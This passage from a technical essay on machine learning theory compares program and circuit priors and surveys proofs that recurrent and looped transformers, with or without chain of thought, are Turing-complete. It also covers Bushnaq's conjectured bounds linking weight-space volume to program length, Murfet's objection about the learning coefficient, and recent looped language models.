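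A feedforward network with independent weights in each layer corresponds to the full list. Suppose a fraction 2^−b of the weight settings for one block of layers make it carry out one step of the rule. If 1,000 blocks draw their weights independently, they all carry out the step with probability 2^(−1,000b). A looped network that uses one block 1,000 times does so with probability 2^−b. Both figures are lower bounds on the function's volume, since other weights might compute the same function in other ways. Still, the looped network's bound does not shrink as the number of steps grows, and there is no obvious bound like this for the feedforward network.

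Lucius Bushnaq, whose slides compared weights to the tapes of a universal machine, makes the same distinction in his 2025 post *Proof idea*. He expects the learning coefficient (a measure of how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as the required accuracy rises) to be related to circuit complexity in feedforward networks, and to program length in recurrent networks and transformers that feed their outputs back in. He calls the second relation only "sort of" right, and in the comments he and a critic agree that the argument gives an upper bound. A looped network may be able to make a prediction with a lower learning coefficient than it would have if it simulated a universal machine and stored a program for it.

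A network can share weights across positions as well as across loop steps. The entry in the last row of the table is so short because the same rule applies to every cell at every step. A looped network with separate weights for each of its 64 positions would still have to learn the same five-gate rule 64 times.

### One input length or all of them

Computing parity for every input length takes an infinite family of circuits, one per length, and the standard definition allows the circuits to be completely different from one another. Suppose a function returns 1 on every input of length n if the nth program halts, and 0 if it doesn't. At each length the function is constant, so its circuit is trivial. Yet no program computes it for all lengths, because that program would solve the halting problem. The rule that small circuits give short programs therefore holds only for a fixed input length.

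The difference affects length generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. Suppose a learner has a separate circuit prior for each input length and has learned parity perfectly for inputs of up to 20 bits. At 21 bits, it still gives parity no more weight than any other function with an equally small circuit. A program prior favours parity at 21 bits because the parity loop already covers that length, whereas a program that computes parity up to 20 bits and then returns 0 needs an additional instruction. If that instruction adds 20 bits to the program, its prior weight is about a millionth of the loop's.

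Padding inputs with zeros does not help a feedforward network learn to handle inputs longer than its training examples. Suppose the network has 40 inputs, but no training example uses more than the first 20. The weights attached to the other 20 inputs always multiply zero, so they have no effect on the training loss, and gradient descent on that loss leaves them at their random starting values. A recurrent network applies the same weights to the 21st bit as to the 20th, so it could handle longer inputs correctly, though its hidden state could still drift into values that it never took during training.

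### Charging for running time

There are two standard ways to bring running time into Kolmogorov complexity. The time-bounded complexity K^t(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within t steps. Leonid Levin's measure Kt has no fixed limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length instead:

Kt(f) = min over programs p for f of [ℓ(p) + log₂ T(p)]

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and T(p) is the number of steps p takes to produce f's table. The logarithm comes from a search that runs all programs in parallel and gives each a share 2^−ℓ(p) of the total time. Program p then finishes after about 2^ℓ(p) × T(p) total steps. The logarithm of that number is ℓ(p) + log₂ T(p), so Kt is about the logarithm of the time it takes to find and run the best program. Unlike K, Kt is computable in principle, because a program that runs for too long cannot attain the minimum.

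Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, turns a similar trade-off into a probability distribution. A program p gets a weight of roughly 2^−ℓ(p)/T(p), so doubling its running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit of code does. Schmidhuber assumed the process that generates our data is unlikely to use enormous amounts of computation.

The speed prior penalises computation much less than the circuit prior does. One run of the Rule 110 example updates 64,000 cells, which adds about 16 bits to the program's penalty under the speed prior, whereas a list of every gate takes 12.8 million bits. For most practical programs, the speed prior is therefore much closer to the program prior than to the circuit prior. It differs substantially from the program prior when running times are astronomical. The program that searches for the first function of 20 bits with no small circuit would incur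 a penalty of at least 1.5 million bits for its running time, which is more than the roughly 1.05 million bits needed to store the function's whole table.

In a comment on the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, Kaarel Hänni gave two reasons for comparing networks with a circuit prior. Networks are already much like circuits, and a small program can run for so long that no small circuit matches it, so a precise link between networks and programs may not exist. Hänni also found it plausible that some circuit prior is "philosophically/physically more correct" than a program prior, but was less sure of this and gave no argument. An argument along Schmidhuber's lines could support it. The processes that produce real data have limited time and material, so a hypothesis that needs 2^1,500,000 steps is a poor account of where the data came from, however short it is.

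Bushnaq needs a weaker assumption, that some program of reasonable length, running time and memory predicts the data well enough. If a learner considers only programs within those limits, its total prediction loss in bits exceeds that program's by at most about the program's length. Bushnaq regards this assumption as a claim about the world that one couldn't prove. Without it, no computable function bounds how long the shortest good program might run.

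There are also good reasons to favour short programs regardless of running time. The loss bound for Solomonoff's method contains no penalty for running time, whereas the speed prior adds log₂ T(p) to it. Slow programs in the mixture make prediction harder to compute, but they do not weaken the guarantee. Many regularities in nature also resemble Rule 110, in that one law applies at every place and moment. It seems wrong to penalise each application of a law separately, because such a prior would favour cruder laws applied over shorter periods.

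Circuit priors also depend more heavily on arbitrary choices. Changing the universal machine changes program length by at most a constant, but changing the set of gates can multiply the size of a circuit. If XOR, which computes the parity of two bits, counts as a single gate, the parity of 1,000 bits takes 999 gates instead of 3,996. The circuit's description, and with it the exponent in the prior, then shrinks by roughly a factor of four.

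The case for penalising computation seems strong to me only if the penalty is logarithmic, and a looped network does not impose even that. If it runs for a fixed number of passes, the natural comparison is with K^t, where t depends on the number of passes and on how much each one can do. A slow program then gets no larger penalty than a fast one of the same length, unless it exceeds the time limit, in which case the network cannot run it at all.

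## How loops, external memory and chain of thought make a network a general computer

A feedforward network with ten layers does ten layers of computation on every input, easy or hard. A Turing machine can run for as long as a task takes, can use more tape as it goes, and applies the same table of rules at every step. To run arbitrary programs, a network likewise needs running time and memory that can grow, and weights that it reuses at every step.

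A type of network is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some choice of weights simulates it. A loop lets the network run for more steps while reusing the same weights. Memory is harder to provide, and the proofs differ mainly in where they put the machine's tape, which can be in the digits of a number, a separate stack, a transformer's context, or text that the model writes and reads back.

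### A tape inside a number

A recurrent network already has a loop, so its power depends on how much its hidden state can hold. The lecture notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) begin with the weakest case, in which all weights are integers and the activation function changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Every unit then holds either 0 or 1, so d units have at most 2^d states. Such a network is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can track parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) with two states, but it cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long string has more 1s than 0s, because the difference between the two counts has no upper limit.

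Fractions remove this limit. In 1995 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, with the tape stored in the digits of a few neurons' values. The notes give a version of the proof that uses stacks, which are lists that change only at the top. One neuron stores the positions of the 1s in a stack of bits, and a 1 at depth i adds 2/3^i to the neuron's value z. If the stack reads 1, 0, 1 from the top, then z = 2/3 + 2/27 = 20/27.

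To read the top bit, the network computes 3z − 1 = 11/9, which the activation function cuts to 1. To remove that bit, it computes 3z − 2 = 2/9, which is the code for the remaining stack 0, 1. To add a new bit b on top, it computes z/3 + 2b/3. A recurrent network can do all of this with weighted sums and cut-offs. Two stacks make a tape. One holds the symbols to the left of the head, and the other holds those to the right. To move the head, the network takes a symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

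This tape can grow only if the number storing it can gain digits. A thousand symbols take about 1,585 bits in this code, but an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for about 15 symbols. If the weights can be any real numbers, the network becomes absurdly powerful, because the infinite digits of one weight can list the right answer for every possible input. The network can then decide any yes-or-no question about strings, including the halting problem.

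*Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung and Siegelmann, 2021) gives a formula for the size of a recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine. With numbers of unlimited precision, a network of 2S + ⌈log₂ Q⌉ + QS + 5 neurons can simulate a machine with Q states and S symbols, taking three steps for each step of the machine. A known universal machine has six states and four symbols, so 40 neurons are enough to run any program.

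Such a small universal machine can take on the order of T^6 steps to imitate T steps of another machine, or about 10^18 steps for T = 1,000. Chung and Siegelmann also describe a faster version that takes about T log T steps, but it needs more neurons as the tape grows. A looped network with a limited number of passes could run far fewer programs on the smallest interpreter than on a larger, faster one.

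### Memory outside the network

Chung and Siegelmann's main result replaces the unlimited digits with a memory that can gain neurons. Each neuron holds at most p symbols, where p can be as small as 2. The network keeps only the symbols nearest the head, between 1 and p on each side. When one side is full, the network pushes a neuron's worth of symbols onto that side's stack, and when the side runs out, it pops a neuron's worth back off. This takes 54 neurons, 14 more than before, plus the two stacks. Without the stacks, a fixed-precision network needs a number of neurons proportional to the tape's length.

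The best-known network with external memory is probably the Neural Turing Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2014. It reads from and writes to a bank of memory cells through smooth operations, so gradient descent can train it. Despite its name, it is not Turing-complete, because its memory bank has a fixed size. Networks with a stack that can grow do not have this limit. Some output probabilities of pushing, popping or doing nothing, which keeps the whole system differentiable. Chung and Siegelmann show that these networks can imitate the growing memory used in their proof, so the proof covers these networks too.

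Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) reduce the count to 13 neurons in *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism*, but each connection multiplies several neurons' values. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how many bits it takes to describe a universal network.

### One step of a Turing machine in a looped transformer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, or piece of text, in its context. In the attention layer, each position scores all the positions it has access to and takes in an average of their contents, weighted by score. A feedforward layer then processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. A plain transformer therefore shares weights across positions, and its memory grows with its input. But its running time is limited because it has a fixed number of layers.

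In the looped transformer that Musat studies, the context serves as the tape of a Turing machine. Each position stores a tape symbol, and one neuron marks the position of the machine's head. Other neurons store the machine's state, but only at the head's position. Each pass through the looped block carries out one step of the machine.

Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number written with its lowest digit first. In the state "carry", if the machine reads a 1, it writes a 0, moves right and stays in that state. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and halts. Suppose the tape reads 1, 1, 0, which is the number 3, and the head is on the first digit.

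The attention layer runs first. One lookup gives a bonus to the position immediately to the left and copies its symbol and state into spare neurons. A second lookup does the same for the position immediately to the right. A third copies the contents of the head's cell to every position, including the first, where the network produces its output.

The feedforward layer then applies the transition rule. For every state q and symbol a, it has a hidden unit that computes ReLU(s_q + v_a − 1), where s_q is 1 if the head is at this position in state q, and v_a is 1 if the position holds the symbol a. The unit outputs 1 only if both are 1. Similar units test the values copied from the left and right neighbours to detect when the head is about to move to this position.

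| Cell | Before the pass | Copied from the left | Unit that fires | After the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, head in "carry" | End marker, no head | Head here, "carry", reading 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, head in "carry" | Head on the left, "carry", reading 1 | 1, head in "carry" |
| 3 | 0 | 1, no head | None | 0 |

In cell 1, the active unit subtracts the old symbol and adds the new one. In cell 2, it switches on the head marker and the "carry" state. Other hidden units erase the old head marker, the old state and the copied values. After two more passes the tape reads 0, 0, 1, which is the number 4, and the machine halts.

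The context gains one blank position per pass, and the head moves at most one cell per pass, so the tape never runs out. All the weights in this construction are −1, 0 or 1, and their number depends on the machine's table of rules, not on the input. Each pair of a state and a symbol needs four hidden units, so a machine with six states and four symbols needs 96, plus the units that erase old values.

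The same neighbour lookups could update every cell of a Rule 110 ring in one pass, with some extra wiring to join the two ends. One copy of the five-gate rule would then be enough for all cells and all steps, as in the shortest of the three descriptions compared earlier.

### Writing the tape down as text

Chain of thought lets an ordinary transformer loop. The model runs all its layers, writes a token, adds it to the context, and runs the same layers again on the longer text. Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers used this way are Turing-complete, but they assumed unlimited precision, hard attention and an unusual way of encoding positions. Hard attention puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, whereas the softmax attention in real models gives every position some weight.

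A model that can only add tokens cannot erase a tape cell, so it has to reconstruct the tape from its history. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how the proofs do this. Each token records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol under the head, the transformer first adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position. It then finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place and reads the symbol written at that step.

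However, attention computes averages, and this lookup needs a sum. If the head is at cell 3, the average move is 0.3 after ten tokens and 0.15 after twenty. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) solve this with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length, here 1. They apply it to (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), where x is the cell and i is the number of tokens. For cell 3, this vector is (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) after ten tokens and (0.15, 0.05, −0.15, −0.05) after twenty. Both point in the same direction, so they are identical after rescaling. The inner product of two rescaled vectors is 1 if they stand for the same cell, and less than 1 otherwise.

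The inner product for cells 2 and 3 is 0.990, but for cells 100 and 101 it is only 5 × 10^−9 below 1, and 32-bit arithmetic cannot distinguish that value from 1. The precision must therefore grow with the length of the computation, but only logarithmically. The attention must also be hard, because softmax would blend the right cell with others that score almost as high.

Other constructions avoid these near ties by writing positions in binary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives explicit sizes for a hard-attention transformer that simulates a Turing machine for up to 2^r tokens. By its formulas, a transformer with 58 layers and a width of 288 could simulate a one-tape machine with six states and four symbols for about a million tokens. That is small by current standards, but a longer run needs a deeper and wider transformer.

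Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, provided that its context window can grow. The transformer uses the window as a queue. At each step it reads the oldest token and writes a new one at the end, and the oldest then drops out. The queue holds the machine's whole tape in circular order, so the window only needs to be about as long as the tape, however many steps the machine takes. They also proved that transformers with a window of length s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s cells of tape.

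Saving memory this way makes the simulation slower, because simulating one step of the machine can require cycling through the whole queue. A million steps on a tape of 1,000 cells could take about a billion tokens. The positional encoding also has to change with the window length, according to an explicit formula, while all the other weights stay the same.

A universal network does not have to store each program in its weights. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) constructs one transformer of constant size that can compute any computable function if the prompt contains a suitable program. Li and Wang note that the weights could instead implement the search behind Levin's measure Kt, so nobody would have to supply the program. This makes it harder to measure a function's complexity by the weights alone, because some of the program's bits may be in the prompt or appear only during the run.

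### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal relate the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering to the running time and memory of a Turing machine. Let t be that number and n the length of the input. Their transformers can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate t tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and with about t + log n cells of memory. Combined with other results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, this gives the following picture:

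| Tokens before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything solvable in linear time, including all finite automata, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can solve |

TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates. P is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. The results in the table assume a precision of about log n bits, which grows with the number of tokens written. The claims about what transformers can do also assume hard attention that averages over ties. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that each token attends only to the tokens before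 it, not to itself, and that the network can normalise a chosen part of its hidden values. The upper limits on chain of thought do not depend on the last three assumptions.

The advantage of chain of thought at logarithmic precision is widely believed but unproven, because nobody has proved that P contains any problem outside TC⁰. The advantage has been proven for transformers with constant precision. Without intermediate tokens, these can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates and does not contain parity. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with about n intermediate tokens they can simulate any finite automaton, including the two-state automaton that computes parity.

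The same paper proves that transformers can simulate every family of polynomial-size circuits using a polynomial number of chain-of-thought tokens. Some of these families compute functions that no program can, such as the one based on the halting problem in the last section. A fixed transformer could not compute that function, because a Turing machine could simulate the transformer. The result needs a family of transformers whose width grows with the input length. Chain of thought with a different network for each input length is therefore still a model of circuits.

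Looping over the layers can be faster than writing tokens, because each pass updates all positions at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that looped transformers can do everything deterministic chain of thought can do in the same number of iterations, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic in the input length. For example, to run a finite automaton on 1,024 symbols, a looped transformer can combine neighbouring transitions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. A chain of thought that tracks the automaton's state symbol by symbol takes 1,024 tokens.

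### Fixed windows and fixed precision

Deployed language models have a fixed window and fixed precision. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that most proofs of Turing-completeness do not apply to any single such model, because the proofs allow the window or the precision to grow with the task. These include proofs for looped transformers that keep the context at the length of the input, since a longer input still needs a longer window. The paper compares such results to circuit families, which use a separate circuit for each input length.

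A fixed model's power then depends on how the surrounding software manages its context. Cui and colleagues prove that if the model replaces the old text with a short summary whenever the window fills up, the whole system is no more powerful than a finite automaton, so it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal. The software can instead keep the full text in a queue. At each step it shows the model the front of the queue, removes one token and adds the model's output at the back. The queue keeps its original length, and the system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose memory is proportional to its input. A window of two tokens is enough. If the model can add two tokens for each one removed, or can read and write an external memory, the system can be Turing-complete.

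The objection is right about the definition, but finite memory is a weak reason to deny that a language model is a computer. A window of 256,000 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, holds about 4.3 million bits. A laptop also has finite memory, and we still describe its behaviour by the programs it runs. Whether the same weights work on longer inputs matters more for the choice between circuits and programs. They do in Li and Wang's construction, apart from the change in positional encoding, and they do in Musat's without any change.

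*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax attention and chain of thought are Turing-complete, so the assumption of hard attention matters less. For inputs that repeat a single letter, it is enough for each token to see only the text before it. For arbitrary inputs, the authors add a relative positional encoding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are, and they show that their construction is not Turing-complete without it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the proof's numerical precision as logarithmic, while Cui and colleagues list it as unbounded.

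### Looped language models in 2025 and 2026

Most language models loop only through the text they write, but several released since 2025 also loop over their layers. The main early ones were Huginn and Ouro. According to *Solve the Loop* (2026), Huginn feeds the input back in on every pass, while Ouro uses it only on the first. Looped models are slow because every token has to go through all the passes in sequence. In December 2026, Liu's *LoopD* made the version of Ouro with 1.4 billion weights produce text up to 5.76 times as fast without changing the output.

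Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained a looped model that came close to an ordinary model of 3.9 billion weights on reasoning and reading comprehension. The looped model had 37% as many weights and used the same amount of computation to answer, but took 1.4 times as much computation to train. In November, *ARLoop* (2026) released a set of fully open looped models with billions of weights.

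A much larger example came in the same month. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai built its 750-billion-weight flagship model around a block of layers that runs twice. Z.ai claims that the model matches others with two to three trillion weights, but released no benchmark scores for it. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses unconfirmed rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also used looped layers.

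The loop over layers is still not a general computer, because running a block twice saves description length but leaves the running time fixed. The experiments in *Parcae* (2026) used average loop counts between 4 and 32. In principle such a model could run longer on harder inputs, but *Solve the Loop* reports that performance drops when the number of passes differs from the number used in training. In current models, the open-ended loop is the chain of thought.

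### Suitable weights exist

All of these theorems establish that suitable weights exist. The 54-neuron network has 2,916 recurrent weights, and the proof gives a value for each. It does not count the other settings that would work as well, so it gives almost no information about how much of weight space they fill, and it leaves open whether a universal network has a program prior. The proof also gives no training method. Chung and Siegelmann point out that ordinary backpropagation cannot train their growing memory directly, because pushing and popping are all-or-nothing operations. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly warns that although there is a transformer that can execute any program from its prompt, training need not produce it.

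## Whether a universal network has a prior over short programs

For a universal network to have a prior over short programs, the share of weight space that runs a program should double for every bit shorter the program is. Lucius Bushnaq's September 2025 post for Goodfire is the most detailed attempt to prove something like this. He derived one error bound for a learner that averages over programs and another for a learner that averages over network weights, then tried to translate between them. The translation from programs to weights is still incomplete.

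### An error bound for programs with limited time and memory

Bushnaq's learner predicts whether an input's label is 0 or 1, and is then given the true label before the next input. Its hypotheses are all strings of exactly T bits, and it initially gives them equal probability. Each string runs as a program on a universal machine that stops after t steps, or earlier if it runs out of its s memory cells. The learner treats the program's output as the probability that the label is 1.

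Let q be any predictor that fits these limits, and let K(q) be the length of its shortest program on this machine. By the padding argument, at least a fraction 2^−K(q) of all the strings run that program. The average over all strings therefore gives any sequence of labels at least 2^−K(q) times the probability that q gives it. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a bound on the total loss in bits:

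loss of the learner ≤ loss of q + K(q)

The bound holds for any number of labels. If q has a program of 1,000 bits and the learner predicts a million labels, the learner's average loss exceeds q's by at most 0.001 bits per label. Switching to a different universal machine requires the usual interpreter, a constant factor more memory, and a time limit of about t log t instead of t.

The derivation requires no assumptions about how the inputs arise. They can come in any order and from any source, and their distribution can change halfway through.

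### The same bound with volume in place of length

For networks, Bushnaq starts with a uniform prior over a cube in weight space. Take any setting w* of the weights and a tolerance ε. Some other settings make nearly the same predictions as w*, in the sense that the log-probabilities differ by at most ε bits for every possible input and both labels. The description length of w* is

C(w*, ε) = −log₂(share of the cube that these settings fill)

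If one setting in 1,024 agrees with w* this closely, C is 10 bits. The average over the whole cube is at least as large as the contribution from these settings, each of which loses at most ε bits more than w* on each label. After N labels,

loss of the learner ≤ loss of w* + C(w*, ε) + Nε

Suppose C is 500 bits at a tolerance of 0.001. Over 100,000 labels, the learner loses at most 600 bits more than w*. Over ten million labels, the last term alone is 10,000 bits. A smaller tolerance would then probably give a better bound, even though C would be larger because fewer settings would agree with w*.

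Singular learning theory, the standard mathematical theory of Bayesian learning in such networks, assumes that all inputs come independently from one distribution. It counts two networks as close if their predictions agree on average over that distribution. Bushnaq instead requires agreement on every possible input. Fewer settings meet this requirement, so the description length is larger, but the bound also covers a classifier trained on photographs of animals outdoors that has to classify animals indoors.

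This guarantee still allows errors on new kinds of input. Two predictors could agree on every outdoor photograph but disagree on indoor ones, and no amount of outdoor data would tell them apart. The learner could then lose up to about C bits on indoor photographs before it settled on the right predictor. The bound also assumes that the learner keeps learning from the indoor labels, which a network with frozen weights cannot do.

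### Two conjectures about translation

The two bounds have the same form, except that one has C where the other has K. Bushnaq proposes two conjectures that would connect them.

The network-to-program conjecture says that, for any weights w*, a learner over programs would lose at most C(w*, ε) bits more than w* does, plus the length of a program that describes the architecture and a small rounding error per label. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network. Large volume would then imply a short program, as in the inequality behind the experiments on random weights.

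Under the program-to-network conjecture, a learner over weights would lose at most K(q) bits more than any program q, plus a fixed number of bits for setting up a universal machine inside the network and, again, a small error per label. This would guarantee that every short program has a large volume, which is the lower bound the sampling experiments lacked. If both conjectures held, switching from programs to networks would matter little more than switching programming languages.

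Bushnaq calls the program-to-network conjecture "likely false" for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, and many such families cannot simulate a universal machine. He first thought that being able to simulate one would be enough for the conjecture to hold, but he then tried and failed to prove it for transformers with chain of thought. The proof may need a cleverer construction, or the architecture may need some further property that nobody has identified. In the comments on the Goodfire post, he says he has not tried recurrent networks.

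### Storing a program in the weights

The attempted proof divides a transformer's weights into two groups. The first group simulates a universal machine and is the same for every program. The second is a memory that holds the program, with one ReLU neuron for each bit. To read the 17th bit, for example, the network produces a query for address 17. The neuron for that address responds, and its output gives the machine the bit's value.

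A short program leaves some storage neurons unused, but these still receive every query. With arbitrary weights, they could respond to queries for other addresses and corrupt the answers, so Bushnaq silences them with very negative biases. As with any silenced unit, the weights are then nearly unconstrained, but the bias has to stay low and the incoming weights must not grow large enough to overcome it.

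To illustrate the effect on volume, suppose that each storage neuron has ten eight-bit weights, or 80 bits in all. Storing one bit of program fixes all 80, while keeping a leftover neuron silent fixes only one. In a memory of 1,000 neurons, a 100-bit program then fixes 100 × 80 + 900 × 1 = 8,900 bits of the weights, and each further bit of program fixes another 79. In an ideal scheme, the same program would fix 100 bits, and each further bit would fix one more. In this bound, the number of bits fixed is therefore 79 times the program length, plus a constant 1,000 for the memory itself.

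All of Bushnaq's constructions so far have a multiplier above one. He had sketched the idea in February 2025 in *Proof idea*, a post that he warned readers not to take too seriously and later said contained many mistakes. In the comments, he reported a multiplier that grew with the number of bits per weight and the width of the residual stream (the list of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer). He thought a better design could reduce it to one, but had no proof.

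In the comments on the later post, he describes two designs that would work. Every bit of every storage weight could hold a bit of the program, so the weights storing the unread end of the program would be free to vary. Or the network could store the program inefficiently, as long as all the remaining bits of the weights were free to vary.

A multiplier of 79 makes the network a poor substitute for Solomonoff induction, because the guaranteed bound on excess loss for a 1,000-bit program rises to at least 79,000 bits, and the learner might need 79 times as much data. But the multiplier matters less for deciding whether the network favours short programs or small circuits, which depends on whether volume shrinks as the program runs for longer. The 57-bit description of Rule 110 would become about 4,500 bits, still far fewer than the 12.8 million needed to list every gate for 1,000 steps. Doubling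 the number of steps would add 79 bits to the description and more than double the length of the gate list.

I think the fixed penalty is the more serious problem. If a network has a million spare storage neurons and each stays silent for half of its possible settings, the lower bound on every program's volume starts at 2^−1,000,000. A bound this weak would allow almost any prior over the functions a learner might realistically meet. It would also weaken as the network grew, whereas lengthening a tape doesn't change each program's share of all possible tapes.

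### The learning coefficient

In singular learning theory, the usual measure of complexity is the learning coefficient, written λ. Let V(ε) be the share of weight space where the expected loss is within ε of the best possible. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so halving the tolerance takes about λ more bits of description. A few simple losses show how it works:

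| Loss near the best weights | Weights with a loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius ε^(1/2) | 1 |
| w₁², while w₂ has no effect | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If a model has d weights and each affects the loss independently, λ is d/2. λ is usually lower in neural networks because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output.

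The coefficient λ also determines how a Bayesian learner's total excess loss grows with the number of examples, n. More data justifies a smaller tolerance ε, and setting ε = 1/n gives an excess of about λ log₂ n bits plus terms that grow more slowly. For λ = 50, the excess is about 1,000 bits after a million examples and 1,500 after a billion.

### Murfet's objection

The mathematician Daniel Murfet challenged the link to Kolmogorov complexity in the comments on *Proof idea*. When a learner chooses among a countable list of hypotheses, its excess loss is at most the logarithm of 1 over the true hypothesis's prior probability. This bound equals K only if one chooses the prior 2^−K. With continuous weights, the excess loss also includes the term λ log n, which grows with the number of data points n, while the prior affects only a constant. Murfet saw no clear reason to care mainly about the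 constant, and concluded that K is central to Solomonoff induction only because its hypotheses are countable.

Bushnaq replied that the architecture puts K into the prior, so nobody has to add it by hand. If a network simulates a universal machine and stores the program in its weights, a uniform prior over weights already favours short programs. He also denied that K contributes only a constant. Each bit of program fixes a certain number of weights, and each weight takes f bits to write down, so the term containing K grows in proportion to f. For continuous weights, he expected (log n)/2 to replace f and program length to replace λ. He had not derived this, but it is plausible because n examples typically determine a weight to within about 1/√n, which takes (log₂ n)/2 bits to write.

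They agreed that λ is at most the program's length times a constant, plus a term for simulating the universal machine that runs the program.

Murfet is right that the two quantities differ, but that does not make K negligible. A single real-valued weight can store a long program in its digits. Suppose a network predicts well only if the first 1,000 binary digits of one weight are correct. Then V(ε) is roughly 2^−1,000 × ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. After a billion examples, the term λ log₂ n is about 15 bits, while the constant is 1,000 bits. The λ term dominates in the limit of infinite data, but with any realistic amount the constant can be far larger.

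The limited precision of weights further complicates the comparison. Murfet accepts that weights in a computer are discrete and that enough data would reveal this. With less data, the continuous theory can still be a good approximation, much as differential equations describe sound in a solid made of atoms.

### Programs that survive errors

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, had already connected λ to program length in a different continuous space, built directly from Turing machines. A Turing machine's table has one row for each combination of state and symbol, and the row specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. In their noisy version, each entry is a probability distribution instead of a fixed choice. A universal machine simulates the table and draws a fresh sample every time it reads an entry. Ordinary programs are the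 points where each distribution gives all its probability to one option.

With six states and four symbols, the table has 24 rows. Each row has three free probabilities for the symbol, five for the state and two for the direction, so the space has 240 dimensions. If a program uses only ten of the rows, the other 140 numbers can take any values without changing its output. The leftover neurons in Bushnaq's transformer lack this complete freedom. In the exchange with Bushnaq, Murfet summarises the theorem as bounding λ at a given program by a quantity related to the program's length. The bound for the learning problem as a whole is then related to the Kolmogorov complexity of the target function.

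A longer program can nevertheless have a lower learning coefficient λ than a shorter one. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that programs that can correct errors as they run have more volume around them. The loss behaves like the square of the probability of a wrong output. Suppose the machine misreads one entry of the table with probability e, and a single misreading makes the output wrong. The loss is then about e², and this entry contributes 1/2 to λ.

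If the program runs the calculation three times and takes a majority vote, each run reads the entry afresh, so the errors are independent and the vote fails with probability about 3e². The loss falls to about 9e⁴, and the entry contributes only 1/4. Keeping the loss below 10^−8 requires e to be under 0.0001 without the vote, but only under about 0.0058 with it. The voting program needs extra instructions and takes three times as long, but with enough data a Bayesian learner could prefer it to a shorter program that computes the same function.

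Murfet and Troiani conclude that Bayesian learning can distinguish between two algorithms with identical outputs. Simplicity as measured by λ therefore includes robustness as well as length.

It is less clear that networks get the same benefit. An error in a weight is the same every time the network uses that weight, so running the same weights three times would only repeat the mistake. A network would need separate copies of the calculation, or a step that rounds its internal values back to 0 or 1 before small errors can accumulate. Bushnaq was considering this kind of rounding as a way to reduce his multiplier, but did not know whether it would work.

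### What happens when the weights are independent

Musat started instead from random weights. Small total weight and short programs go together in his looped transformer, but he also showed that a prior that draws weights independently need not favour both as the network grows. This result has two cases, depending on m, the expected number of nonzero weights.

As m grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. The network stores its weights to a fixed precision, so every nonzero weight has a minimum size. The number of nonzero weights also rarely falls far below its average. For m = 10,000, the chance of having 5,000 or fewer nonzero weights is at most 0.04% by Musat's inequality.

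If m approaches a finite limit, almost every network produces no output. To produce output, a network needs an internal value with a nonzero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. A few nonzero weights scattered over a huge network almost never include such a pair. The chance that a network ever produces output or halts is at most 2m²/d, where d is the total number of weights. With m = 100 and d = 10 million, this bound is 0.2%.

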